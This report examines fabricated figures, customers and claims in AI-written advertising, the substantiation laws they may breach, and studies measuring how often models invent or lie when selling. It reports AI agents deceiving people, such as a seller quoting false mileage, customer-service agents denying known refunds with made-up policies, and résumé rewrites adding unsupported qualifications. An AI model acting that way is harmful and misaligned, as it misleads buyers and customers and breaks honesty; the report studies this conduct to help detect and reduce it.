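# Fabricated statistics, results and testimonials in AI-written advertising, and the laws that require proof

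## What counts as a claim, as evidence and as an invention

Companies increasingly use language models, programs that learn patterns from large collections of text and generate new text in reply to a prompt, to write advertisements. The practice is slightly older than ChatGPT. *DeepGen* (Golobokov, Chai and colleagues, 2022) described a Microsoft system that composed search ads from advertisers' web pages and already served about 4% of the ads on Bing. Meta gave Facebook advertisers a similar tool in November 2023. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) reported a ten-week trial of a later version, with nearly 35,000 advertisers and 640,000 variations of ad text. Models also write product listings and hold sales conversations with shoppers.

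Some AI-written advertising contains statistics, test results or customers that have no source. An early version of the Microsoft system could offer "Free Shipping" or "15% Discount" when the advertiser's page mentioned neither. Such inventions can breach long-standing laws. American law requires advertisers to have evidence for factual claims before they publish them, and British and European law requires traders to produce the proof.

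### Kinds of claim

Consider an invented product, a bedside lamp. Its maker keeps an evidence file, meaning the product records, test reports and real customer statements against which someone can check an advertisement. The lamp's file holds a single document, an in-house survey in which 31 of 48 users said they slept better. A language model then writes an advertisement with these five lines:

- "65% of users sleep better."
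- "Clinically proven to cut time to fall asleep by 37%."
- "Trusted by 10,000 customers."
- A few words of praise from "Dana, nurse".
- "The loveliest lamp you will ever own."

Only the last line needs no proof. Lawyers call it puffery, which is praise too vague or too plainly subjective for the law to require evidence. *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, a guide from the law firm Kelley Drye, applies the term to statements that nobody could prove true or false and to exaggerations that no one is likely to believe. The other four lines contain objective claims, which evidence could prove or disprove.

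Some phrases are hard to classify as either puffery or objective claims. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models write sales pitches for real products, including a watch case. One pitch promised "high-quality materials", which looks like puffery because nobody can measure it directly. El and Zou nonetheless treated the phrase as leaning towards misrepresentation, because vague praise can still inflate a buyer's expectations. Another pitch for the same case named the material as silicone, which is clearly an objective claim. The original product description did not mention silicone.

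An advertisement can also make claims without stating them. Staff of the American Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, give the example of a vitamin advertisement stating that 90% of cardiologists take the product. This also implies that the vitamin benefits the heart, and the advertiser must be able to support both claims. FTC staff look for the "net impression" of the whole advertisement, including its pictures and the product's name. "65% of users sleep better" similarly implies that the lamp is the reason they sleep better. Dana's profession suggests that the praise is based on some medical judgement.

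Lawyers call "clinically proven" an establishment claim, meaning one that states or implies a certain level of proof. In its 1984 policy statement on advertising substantiation, the FTC gave "tests prove", "doctors recommend" and "studies show" as examples, and expected any firm using such words to have at least the support it advertises. The lamp maker would need a clinical study that found 37%. When an advertisement does not refer to its evidence, the required proof is often more flexible, and the view of experts in the field typically carries the most weight, according to training material from ANA (2024), the American advertisers' association. A model that adds "clinically proven", a stock phrase in health advertising, can therefore raise the standard of proof its user must meet.

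### False, unsupported, fabricated, or a lie

False, unsupported and fabricated claims are easy to confuse with one another and with lies. A claim is false when the facts contradict it. It is unsupported when the advertiser lacks adequate evidence for it, even if it is true. It is fabricated when it is unsupported and the writer or model made up its specific content, such as the figure, the study or the customer. It is a lie when the speaker states it knowing it is untrue.

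The 37% figure is unsupported today because nobody has timed the lamp's users, and it is fabricated because the model produced it without a source. Nobody can call it false, though, and a trial next year might even confirm it. If the file is complete, no clinical test exists, so the words "clinically proven" are already false. "Trusted by 10,000 customers" may be true, since the firm may have sold that many lamps, but without a sales record the model can only have made the number up. Dana is also a fabrication, because the file holds no statement from her.

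Some studies define fabrication differently from this report, which matters when comparing their figures. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts an attribute added to a product listing as a fabrication only if the product lacks it, so an invented attribute that happens to be true is not counted. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) distinguishes "hard fabrication", a claim that the shop's catalogue data show to be false, from "embellishment", a plausible claim that the catalogue cannot confirm. Under the definitions above, an invented attribute is a fabrication even if it happens to be true, and so is an embellishment if the model made up its content.

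Whether a model is lying is harder to judge, because it depends on what information the model has. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports a fairly clear case from its bargaining experiments, in which a seller agent running Claude Opus 4.7 had private information about its own costs and named a price floor about a dollar above its true one. More often, the output alone isn't enough to tell. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model telling a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model could produce that same sentence for any of three reasons. It may lack information and complete the sentence in a familiar way. It may have access to mixed evidence but agree with the user because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's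 false belief serves.

Reading a model's written reasoning is of limited help in detecting false claims. *Trilemma* (2026) put agents in conflicts between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, and examined whether they acknowledged in their reasoning that a claim was false before sending it. Of 20 agents that did, 18 argued the doubt away before sending, and 12 of those ended up treating the false claim as true. With an instruction to be honest, 28 agents made false claims, compared with 30 without it, but the number that acknowledged the falsehood in their reasoning fell from 21 to 12. An investigator who counted only acknowledged falsehoods would have recorded a large improvement, although nearly as many agents were still sending people false claims.

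Advertising law mostly avoids this difficulty, because liability depends on whether the advertiser had support for the claim. The FTC reasoned in 1984 that an objective claim implies that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it. Consumers would rely on the claim less if they knew that no such basis existed, so publishing without one is itself deceptive, whatever the advertiser believed. A firm that finds its proof afterwards has still broken the rule, although the FTC may then decide that the case is not worth bringing. Falsity is a separate charge. According to FTC staff, what reasonable consumers understand determines what an advertisement claims, whatever the marketer intended. The rule predates language models by decades, but it suits advertising they write because it requires establishing what proof a lamp's maker held on the day the advertisement ran, rather than what the model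 knew about the lamp.

### Grounded, yet perhaps unproven

The first line of the lamp advertisement seems to be the honest one, because anyone can trace its 65% to the survey (31 out of 48 is 64.6%). Engineers call it grounding when each claim in a text is tied to a passage or figure in a named source that supports it. Researchers who build ad-writing systems already test for this. In the evaluation of *Design Your Ad* (2026), human judges rejected a text that promised "Blue Light Protection" because the list of approved selling points included only "Smart Eye Care Mode". They also rejected a text saying that a sealant "permanently" resists discolouration, because "permanently" was not on the list. A judge that strict might also object to the lamp advertisement, because the users in the survey *said* they slept better and the advertisement leaves out "said".

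Substantiation, by contrast, is the evidence that an advertiser must hold for an objective claim, usually before publication. It has to be good enough to support what consumers take the claim to mean. The survey is weak substantiation because it had no control group of similar people who used an ordinary lamp and answered the same question. FTC staff explain that improvement in the treated group alone may come from a placebo effect, a spontaneous change in health, or something else unrelated to the product. Suppose that 30 of 48 people with an ordinary lamp had also reported better sleep. The 65% would be as well grounded as before, but we could learn next to nothing about the lamp from the survey. The sample is also small. Even if the 48 were a random draw from all buyers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 77%.

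The FTC staff's guidance includes a very similar example. An advertisement for a supplement promises dramatic improvements in memory and accurately reports that more than 75% of customers in a satisfaction survey noticed one. Staff conclude that the survey is a collection of anecdotes and does not substantiate any benefit. The guidance lacks the force of law. It concerns health-related products, which seems to include a lamp advertised as improving sleep, even if its maker considers it furniture. Another of the staff's examples is a phone app for insomnia.

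A more carefully worded line, "In our survey, 31 of 48 users said they slept better", is literally true and would pass the strictest grounding check. But readers would probably still conclude that the lamp works, and the maker would need evidence that it does.

A claim can also be substantiated but ungrounded, as when a firm has a sound trial that was left out of the files given to the model. The source itself may be poor. Golobokov and colleagues counted an ad as factual if the advertiser's landing page supported it, so a model could pass their test by repeating an unproven claim from that page.

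### How a model comes to write "37%"

A model writes copy from a brief that gives some product facts, an instruction and perhaps a tone and a length. It generates the text a word or part of a word at a time, picking each according to probabilities that depend on the brief and on what it has written so far. Advertisements for sleep products are full of percentages, so after "clinically proven to cut time to fall asleep by", a number is by far the most likely continuation, whether or not the brief contains one. Nothing in the basic procedure looks the number up. Confident output without a basis is usually called hallucination, and *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) lists information absent from the supplied context as one of its types.

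*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical explanation of why models make up facts. A model can't infer arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, from patterns. After the first phase of training, its error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, it should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, compared with zero for "I don't know", so developers who optimise for these tests end up with models that guess. The guesses are often too specific, such as "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn".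 According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers, so a plausible fabrication can earn a model more reward than admitting ignorance.

This account only partly fits the lamp example. The model cannot recall a figure for the lamp's effect, because nobody has tested the lamp and no training text contains one. But an advertisement doesn't need a statistic the way a question needs an answer, so the model can always leave the figure out. The copy would only be duller, so whether the model invents a figure depends largely on whether anything penalizes dull copy.

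### Four routes for the pressure to persuade

A persuasion objective is any instruction, incentive, selection rule or training reward that favours text because it persuades or sells. An instruction is the clearest example. Salvi and colleagues told shopping assistants to steer readers towards randomly designated "sponsored" books, and the assistants described those books with more superlatives, appeals to popularity and embellishment than the others. In a comparison group without the instruction, the wording for sponsored and other books barely differed. However, that group saw the books' original catalogue descriptions, which limits what the comparison shows.

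An incentive can lead AI agents to invent product claims even when no one asks for a sales pitch. In Yang and colleagues' simulated marketplace, each merchant agent sees some of its product's true attributes and its rivals' current listings, and buyers prefer listings that advertise more desirable attributes. Agents added attributes that their products lacked, with claims like "fully waterproof" or "clinically tested", even when instructed to be honest. They added far fewer once the researchers made such inventions reduce their sales and prompted them to reflect on the loss, which is good evidence that the incentive caused the inventions.

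Selection leaves the model alone and filters what it writes. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes a loop of this kind:

1. A language model writes five variants of an advertisement.
2. A second model ranks them by predicted performance.
3. The first model sees the ranking and writes five more.
4. The second model ranks all ten, and the top variant goes to a person for review.

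A live test then moves traffic away from the weaker versions of an ad. *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (2025) presents a tool that generates, optimises and ranks product claims intended to be compliant as well as persuasive. Suppose one version in ten contains an invented figure, and that figure makes it the winner. The fabrication rate, the share of texts that contain something fabricated, is then 10% for the texts written but close to 100% for the texts customers see. A fabrication rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which texts were counted.

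A training reward builds the preference into the model. El and Zou had a model write competing pitches for a product, let 20 simulated customers choose between them, and trained the model on the pitches that the majority chose. The silicone watch case came from an extended version of this method, in which the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. In the formal set-up, the customers see the pitches but not the product description, so they cannot reward accuracy.

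Meta's ad-writing model, AdLlama, learned from real behaviour. Jiang and colleagues collected pairs of past advertisements that differed only in their text, marked the one with the higher click-through rate as preferred, and used the pairs to build a scoring model. They then adjusted the language model to maximise the average value of

$$r_\theta(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x),\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right] - \alpha\,\mathrm{length}(y)$$

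Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the text the model writes, and $r_\theta$ scores how much that text appeals to people who click on ads. The second term penalises drift from a reference model, and the third penalises length. No term measures whether $y$ is true or whether $x$ supports it. The drift penalty may preserve some of the reference model's caution, and advertisers still choose which variants to run. Meta's delivery system then favours the variants that perform best, which adds a second round of selection for performance after the training reward.

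When several of these routes combine, the finished copy does not show which one produced a number. The lamp's 37% could have come from a prompt that pushed for strong claims, a rival's bolder listing, a ranking model's selection from ten drafts, a reward learned from clicks, or simply the conventions of sleep advertising.

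## How often models invent claims when asked to sell or persuade

Four studies from 2026 measured how often models make false or unsupported claims when asked to promote something or given a commercial reason to mislead. Unlike El and Zou's models, none of these had extra training on customers' choices. The published rates range from 0% to 97%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

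### Claims, texts and conversations

Three of the lamp advertisement's four objective claims are fabricated, a rate of 75% per claim and 100% per text. If the maker runs nine more advertisements, each with four claims that the evidence file supports, the rates across all ten fall to 7.5% per claim and 10% per text.

Longer texts also look worse when the unit is the text. If a model invents each claim independently with probability $p$, a text with $n$ claims contains at least one invention with probability

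$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 2%, the chance of at least one invented claim is 8% for an advertisement with four claims and 64% for a product page with 50, although the model is equally reliable in both. Both figures are lower if inventions cluster in certain texts. In sales conversations, the rate can be measured per answer or per conversation. A seller that answers five questions and misleads the buyer once has a rate of 20% per answer and 100% per conversation.

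### An ordinary request to improve a text

Résumé rewriting is the closest of the four tasks to commercial copywriting, because a résumé advertises a person. In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, Takano (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 tailor ten synthetic résumés to two job descriptions each, with three attempts per job description, which gave 60 rewrites. The prompt was meant to resemble what a typical developer would write, and it neither encouraged invention nor warned against it.

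For each résumé, Takano had one list of every claim in the original and another of plausible qualifications the candidate lacked, such as a certificate or experience with a particular program. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from a different company, compared the rewrites with both lists.

Of the 60 rewrites, 58 contained at least one unsupported claim. The average was 6.8 per rewrite, or 408 in total:

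- 237 were new claims with no basis in the original.
- 81 were existing claims that the model had altered, for instance by inflating a role or a figure.
- 57 matched the list of things the candidate lacked.
- The remaining 33 were invented identities and dropped qualifiers, such as a missing "basic" in front of a skill.

Takano does not count invented numbers separately. Takano groups inflated sales figures with inflated job titles, and entirely new figures with all other new claims.

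Takano had left names and contact details out of the résumés to protect privacy, but in six of the 60 rewrites the model made some up without being asked. Résumés normally start with a name, and the model seems to have filled the gap. Advertisements have conventional slots too, such as the name and job under a customer's praise, so "Dana, nurse" could easily be the same kind of error, though Takano's experiment did not test that.

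The 97% sounds worse than it is, because a résumé contains many claims and dropping the word "basic" once is enough to make a rewrite fail. Some findings are also debatable. When Takano checked 20 texts by hand without seeing the verdicts, Takano's judgments matched them on 17, and all three disagreements concerned mild embellishments. The average of 6.8 is more informative because it can still vary when nearly every text has at least one finding.

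In a small follow-up, Claude Fable 5, a newer model, rewrote each résumé once for each job description, with the same baseline prompt. It invented no identities, and the average number of findings fell by about a third, to 4.65. Yet 18 of its 20 rewrites still contained at least one finding, so the share of affected texts hardly reflects the improvement.

### When the instruction is to sell

Unlike Takano, Salvi and colleagues told the model to persuade. They could also compare descriptions that the same model wrote for promoted and unpromoted products.

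The study's 2,012 participants, all regular readers of e-books, chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Gemini 3 Pro or DeepSeek v3.2). A random fifth of the books on display counted as sponsored, so a shopper choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time. Of the participants who used the search page, which put sponsored books at the top, 22.4% chose one. The figure was 26.8% with a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but used the original catalogue descriptions, a difference small enough to be chance. When the chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored books, 61.2% of participants chose one.

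Outright fabrication, meaning a claim that the catalogue contradicts, was 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of the others. Appeals to popularity were 33 points more common, and embellishment 43 points. Three other models labelled each description, and a label counted only when all three agreed.

These figures are differences between two rates. A gap of 3 points could mean 3% of sponsored descriptions against none of the others, or 10% against 7%. Salvi and colleagues plot the underlying rates on a chart but give numbers only for the gaps. Still, the rate for the other books cannot be below zero, so at least about 3% of sponsored descriptions contained an outright fabrication, and at least 43% contained an embellishment.

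The 43% could be too low or too high. The embellishment label covered only unconfirmed statements about a book's reception or cultural standing, such as "readers report being deeply moved". An invented plot detail got neither label unless the catalogue contradicted it. The three models that did the labelling also missed a quarter of the embellishments that two researchers found by hand in a sample of 75 descriptions. The figure could be too high because the catalogue came from reader-voted lists of the best books of the past two decades. Real reviews of famous novels may well have been in the training text, so some of the statements labelled as embellishments could be true.

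A model has no such memories of a bedside lamp that nobody has reviewed. The lamp also lacks the star ratings and review counts that came with every book in the catalogue, which gave the models real evidence of popularity to cite. I therefore expect models to invent more about an obscure product than about a celebrated book, though Salvi and colleagues tested only books.

It is doubtful that the inventions helped to sell anything. Three tactics were associated with participants choosing a sponsored book: adding caveats to the rival books, describing the rivals in flat language, and tying the sponsored book to the reader's tastes. Neither embellishment nor fabrication had a clear association with the choice. Fabrication was rare, so the estimate for it is very imprecise. The models also chose their own tactics, so none of these results prove cause and effect. Still, a shop that forbade its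 assistant to invent things might not lose many sales.

The prompt told the model that participants had consented to deception, but that sentence probably had little effect on the tactics the models used. The researchers removed it for another group, whose participants saw "Sponsored" labels, and the models used nearly the same tactics at nearly the same rates. The labels also made little difference to shoppers, 55.5% of whom still chose a sponsored book.

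Most of those books were good, so models could praise them honestly. Selling a bad product is a harder test. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models as sellers of 15 products, of which five were good, five were mixed and five had serious known defects. The seller could see the product's true features, its marketing claims and its defects. A scripted buyer asked five factual questions, and fixed rules classified each answer as accurate, misleading or false. Each conversation's score was the share of answers that were misleading or false.

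Over 1,350 conversations, the researchers varied the quality of the product, the wording of the instructions and the reward on offer. The instructions ranged in five steps from a ban on manipulation to explicit permission, and the reward ranged from "Your performance is not tracked" to 100 points per sale. Product quality had the largest effect. On average, lowering it by one step changed the score about three times as much as moving one step in the instructions, while the reward barely mattered. Even with permission to mislead, the models did not do so routinely. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of only 19% under that instruction across all products and rewards.

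In one sample conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro is selling a 2019 car that has 150,000 km on it, has been in two minor collisions and is due for a new timing belt. When asked about the mileage, it answers 90,000 km. It calls the collisions "very minor cosmetic bumps" and hints that a cheaper rival may come with hidden dealership fees.

The model repeated the false mileage of 90,000 from the car's listing, although the true number was also in its file. The hint about hidden fees is closer to a fabrication, since nothing in the buyer's comparison suggests any.

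The same conversation gives some reason to treat the scores as approximate. The rules marked the answer about known problems as accurate, although it mentions only "typical wear items like belts", which would hardly tell a buyer that the timing belt is due. The labels printed beside the five answers also mark four as false or misleading, but the printed score counts three. However, Zaman and colleagues checked 30 classifications by hand and agreed with all of them. Two of the results may also belong to older models, because the paper's technical list gives GPT-5 as the identifier for the model labelled GPT-5.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for the one labelled DeepSeek V4 Pro.

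### When the model knows the truth

A seller with the true mileage in its file has no excuse, but in many settings a false claim could simply be a mistake. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduced a test called KnownLieBench that removes most of this doubt. It covers customer service, where a company may profit from denying people what it owes them. Each case works as follows:

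1. The model reads a company policy and a customer's record, then answers a neutral question, such as whether this customer is entitled to a refund to the original payment method. There is no customer present and no incentive to say no.
2. If the model gets the answer wrong, the researchers leave the case out of the deception score.
3. If it gets the answer right, the same model deals with a simulated customer for up to ten turns.
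4. Another model, GPT-5.1, reads the conversation. It can report a false claim only by quoting the agent's exact words.

The test has 112 cases in eight areas, including airline refunds, security deposits and vehicle recalls. In 64 cases the customer is owed something, and only these count towards the main result. The other 48, where refusal is correct, test whether the models can recognise a justified denial. Where the researchers published pass rates, the models answered the neutral question correctly in at least 89% of the cases where the customer was owed something.

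Each of the 18 models received the cases under three kinds of instruction. The control instructions gave it no reason to deny the claim. The incentive instructions gave it a private business objective, such as keeping money inside the company, but did not mention lying. The third kind ordered it to deny the entitlement, give a false explanation, and follow some worked examples.

No model with a published control rate made false claims in more than 2.1% of control conversations. The average rate across all 18 models was 24–25% under the incentive alone and about 69% with direct orders.

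In the incentive condition, all but one of the models fell into two groups, so few were close to the average. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, stayed below 5% however much the simulated customer trusted them. Eleven others ranged from 22% to 54%, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro the highest. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash fell in between, at 9–16%.

The models differed again when they were ordered to lie. GPT-5.5 still made no false claims, and Claude Opus 4.8 made almost none. Claude Sonnet 5's rate of false claims rose from under 2% to more than 35%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's reached about 87%. Without orders, Gemini 2.5 Flash made false claims far less often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but a test that used only explicit orders would have made the two look about equally deceptive.

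In the two deceptive conditions combined, between 82% and 96% of the lies outside debt collection involved a false policy, such as a made-up rule about opened packages. The agents invented facts to support their refusals, much as a copywriter might invent a study. The knowledge check does not cover every such fact, since it establishes only that the model knew what the customer was owed. Some counted lies, such as an invented fee, came up in conversations where the agent also disclosed the remedy. Counting only lies from conversations where the agent never disclosed it lowers the rate under incentive from 21.9% to 14.7% for the 15 models with stored transcripts.

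An incentive had a large effect in KnownLieBench, but promised points hardly mattered in the sales experiment. The difference probably comes from the comparison groups. Every seller in the sales experiment already had a product to sell, so the points only restated that goal, while the control condition in KnownLieBench removed the conflict of interest altogether. Together, the results suggest that having a side to argue for matters more than the size of the reward in the prompt.

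A more important difference is that a refund agent has a document stating the truth and must contradict it to lie. A model writing an advertisement for the lamp usually has no document on the question, so it can invent "37%" without contradicting anything. Models that almost never contradict a document may often invent claims when they have no information. Claude models illustrate this, although the tests used different versions. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 almost never denied a known entitlement when they had an incentive to, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 added unsupported claims to at least 90% of the résumés they rewrote. A near-zero score in customer service is therefore weak evidence that a model won't invent details missing from a product brief.

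### Factual rules and a human check

Since so many of these inventions come from gaps, one remedy is to tell the model to leave gaps alone. Takano tried this by adding strict factual rules to the prompt. The rules barred the model from adding anything unsupported, upgrading qualifiers, moving experience to a different field or covering up gaps. A third set of 60 rewrites used the original prompt, and a human reviewer then corrected each text against the sheet of true claims.

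| Version | Rewrites with at least one finding | Average findings per rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 97% | 6.80 |
| Prompt with factual rules | 50% | 0.92 |
| Original prompt, before human review | 97% | 6.88 |
| Original prompt, after human review | 75% | 2.82 |

The rules removed 86% of the findings and all of the invented identities, with almost no downside. Half of the rewrites still contained something unsupported, usually a new claim of the kind the rules prohibited. Those rewrites averaged fewer than two findings, compared with about seven without the rules. This leaves much less to correct if a company has a person check every text, but a company that publishes automatically would still publish unsupported claims in half of its texts.

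Takano, the human reviewer, caught every invented identity but only about 55% of the new unsupported claims, even with the correct answers at hand and a fixed checklist that began with numbers. The review also introduced an error into one clean text. Plausible additions are hard to spot because nothing about them looks wrong, so a reviewer has to search the source to find that they aren't there. With only one reviewer, the experiment doesn't show how much better or worse others would do.

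Review did clearly help with one kind of false claim. As a trap, each job description included a requirement that the candidate did not meet. Review cut the share of rewrites implying that the candidate met it from 47% to 2%, compared with 5% under the factual rules. This is probably because the last step on the reviewer's checklist was to go through the job requirements one at a time. The advertising equivalent would be to list what buyers most want to hear about a product and check those claims first. Takano did not test the rules and the review together, though they seem well suited to being combined.

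The factual rules lowered the ratings for how well each rewrite fitted the job. A judging model gave these ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, without regard to accuracy. The original prompt scored 4.88 and the prompt with rules 4.55, because a model can make candidates fit a job better by inventing qualifications. This matters for marketing because a company that generated both versions and kept the one with the better fit would tend to discard the version written under the rules.

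Instructions seemed to work better in Zaman and colleagues' sales experiment, where the rate of misleading or false answers stayed below 5% when the prompt banned manipulation. Part of the difference comes from counting errors per answer. If 5% of answers were bad and errors were independent, about 23% of five-question conversations would contain at least one bad answer. The task was also easier, because the product file contained an answer to each question, whereas a model writing a résumé has to decide what to mention.

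A general appeal to honesty may do less than concrete rules. In *Trilemma*'s experiments, telling agents to be honest hardly changed how many made false claims. Takano's rules named specific things to avoid, such as upgrading a qualifier, so the model did not have to decide whether a small improvement counted as dishonest. The tasks and models differ too much for a firm comparison, but adding "use no figure that is not in the file" to a brief would be easy to try.

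### From résumés and refunds to advertisements

The main results sit side by side below, with the unit for each.

| Study | What the model wrote | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takano | Résumés rewritten for a job | Whole résumé | 97% with at least one unsupported claim |
| Salvi and colleagues | Book descriptions, with orders to promote some | One book's description | Outright fabrication 3 points more common for promoted books |
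| KnownLieBench | Customer-service replies under a business incentive | Whole conversation | 24–25% on average, from 0% to 54% by model |
| Zaman and colleagues | A seller's answers to factual questions | Share of five answers | 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with permission to mislead |

The table's 30-fold gap between résumés and book descriptions partly reflects how failures were counted, so it does not show that models are 30 times as dishonest when writing résumés. Changing the unit alone could close much of the gap, because a résumé offers dozens of chances to fail and a book description only a few. The definitions also differ. A résumé failed if it contained anything its source did not support, while a book description failed only if it contradicted the catalogue. If we count embellishments too, at least 43% of the promoted descriptions contained something the catalogue did not support, which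 is much closer to the résumé result.

An advertiser also cannot pick a trustworthy copywriting model from a ranking on some other task. Zaman and colleagues compared how six models ranked for manipulation in five settings, including bargaining, debate and sales. The average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The model that ranked highest for manipulation in debates ranked lowest in sales. With only six models, each comparison is noisy, but an average this close to zero is little evidence that some models are honest in every setting. The good results of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at the refund desk may not carry over to product pages.

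None of the four studies counted invented statistics or customer quotations in advertisements, so they don't show how often the lamp's maker should expect a "37%" or a "Dana". Takano's results do make it likely that a model will add unsupported material to promotional text when the brief is thin and no rule forbids it, even if nobody asks for exaggeration. The book experiment suggests that these additions will more often be vague acclaim than statements that the seller's own records disprove. Vague acclaim would be harder to catch, because a checker looking only for contradictions would miss it. The sales experiment suggests that the problem will be worst for weak products.

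Models could invent claims more or less often in actual advertisements than in these experiments. An advertisement makes fewer claims than a résumé, which lowers the rate of invention per text. But advertisements typically use more percentages and testimonials than book recommendations do, which could raise the rate at which models invent them.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since these tests. The only direct comparison between generations here is of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Fable 5, and it includes only 20 rewrites by the newer model. If later models continue the trend, each text will contain fewer invented claims, but most texts will still contain some. An advertiser who reads only a few samples could then notice the improvement and miss the remaining inventions.

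## What happens to accuracy when models are optimised to persuade

The models in the four studies above only followed a prompt. A company can also use an audience's reactions to choose which texts to publish or to train its model. Experiments suggest that this makes texts more persuasive and often less accurate. Accuracy fell sharply in some political conversations, but in the one experiment on sales pitches it fell so little that part of the drop may be noise. Companies that train ad-writing models on clicks have published their sales gains but very little about accuracy.

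### Picking winners without a fact check

The basic loop has three steps:

1. The model writes two or more versions of a text from the same brief.
2. An audience scores each version for appeal. The audience may be real people who click or don't, simulated customers, or a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict such reactions.
3. The system publishes the version with the highest score, or adjusts the writing model so that similar texts become more likely. Then it starts again.

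Suppose the model writes two advertisements for the bedside lamp, one promising "a warm, dim light" and the other promising to cut the time to fall asleep by 37%. If 56 of 100 shoppers prefer the second, it wins. No step uses the evidence file. The shoppers haven't seen it, and they click or buy before trying the lamp, so they can only count the 37% claim against the advertisement if it seems implausible. Returns and complaints would give some indication of whether the claim is true, but they arrive later, and none of the systems described below learned from them.

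Some arithmetic shows how quickly inventions can spread this way. Let $f$ be the share of drafts that contain a fabrication, and let $q$ be the probability that a fabricated draft beats a clean one. If the system keeps the better of two drafts, the share of winners with a fabrication is

$$f^2 + 2f(1-f)q$$

The first term covers pairs in which both drafts contain a fabrication, and the second covers pairs in which only one does. If fabrications make no difference to which draft wins, $q$ is 50% and the share stays at $f$. If 2% of drafts contain a fabrication and these beat clean drafts 60% of the time, the share among winners is 2.4%. Even if they always win, it is just under 4%, so one round of choosing between two drafts can at most double the share. Repetition has a larger effect. If the model learns to reproduce the winners, the same 60% win rate raises the share from 2% to about 11%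 over ten rounds. Choosing among more drafts also speeds up the increase. With 12 drafts per round and fabrications that always win, the share rises from 2% to about 22% in one round.

### One round of training on sales pitches

El and Zou ran one round of this loop, using 1,024 product descriptions from Amazon's electronics category for training and another 1,024 for testing. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). For each product, a model wrote two competing pitches, with instructions to sell it while staying true to its description. GPT-4o mini played the 20 simulated customers, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, using a short biography for each.

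The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, learns only from the winning pitches, by minimising this loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(w_j\mid d_j)$$

Here $N$ is the number of products in the training set, $d_j$ is the description of product $j$, and $w_j$ is the winning pitch for that product, together with the reasoning the model wrote before the pitch. $p_\theta(w_j\mid d_j)$ is the probability that the model writes $w_j$ when given $d_j$. A smaller loss means the winning pitches have become more probable. The description appears only as the model's input, and no term compares the pitch with it, so a winning pitch that invents a material counts as much as one that doesn't.

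The model that wrote the silicone watch case pitch was trained with the second method, text feedback. Before training, its pitch for the watch case made no claim about the material. Text feedback adds a term for predicting customers' comments, which contain more information than a bare choice, but that information is still about appeal.

El and Zou had GPT-4o check each test pitch for misrepresentation, using a question based on the American ban on unfair or deceptive practices. They repeated the whole experiment with customers defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The table gives the share of pitches GPT-4o flagged. The figures in brackets are the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, in percentage points above 50%.

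| Model and type of customer | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, biographies | 0.91% | 1.43% (+0.08) | 1.27% (+0.52) |
| Llama, biographies | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6.26) | 2.60% (+5.93) |
| Qwen, demographic profiles | 1.17% | 1.27% (+3.99) | 1.24% (+7.75) |
| Llama, demographic profiles | 2.44% | 2.70% (+8.82) | 3.58% (+7.09) |

*Moloch's Bargain* reports in its abstract that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both numbers come from Llama with biographical customers, but from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning raised sales by 6.3 percentage points and misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while text feedback raised sales by 5.9 points and misrepresentation by 14.0%. The sales gains are in percentage points, but the 14.0% is relative to a low starting rate. Misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches,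 or about three more in every 1,024.

The rise from 2.28% to 2.60% may well be noise. Those figures are averages of three runs in which GPT-4o judged the pitches. It flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the untrained Llama's pitches, and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% after text feedback, so nearly all of the difference comes from the first run. The untrained Qwen also scored 0.91% in one experiment and 1.17% in the other, although it had not yet learned from either type of customer. By the usual sample-size formula, distinguishing 2.28% from 2.60% reliably would take about 36,000 pitches from each version.

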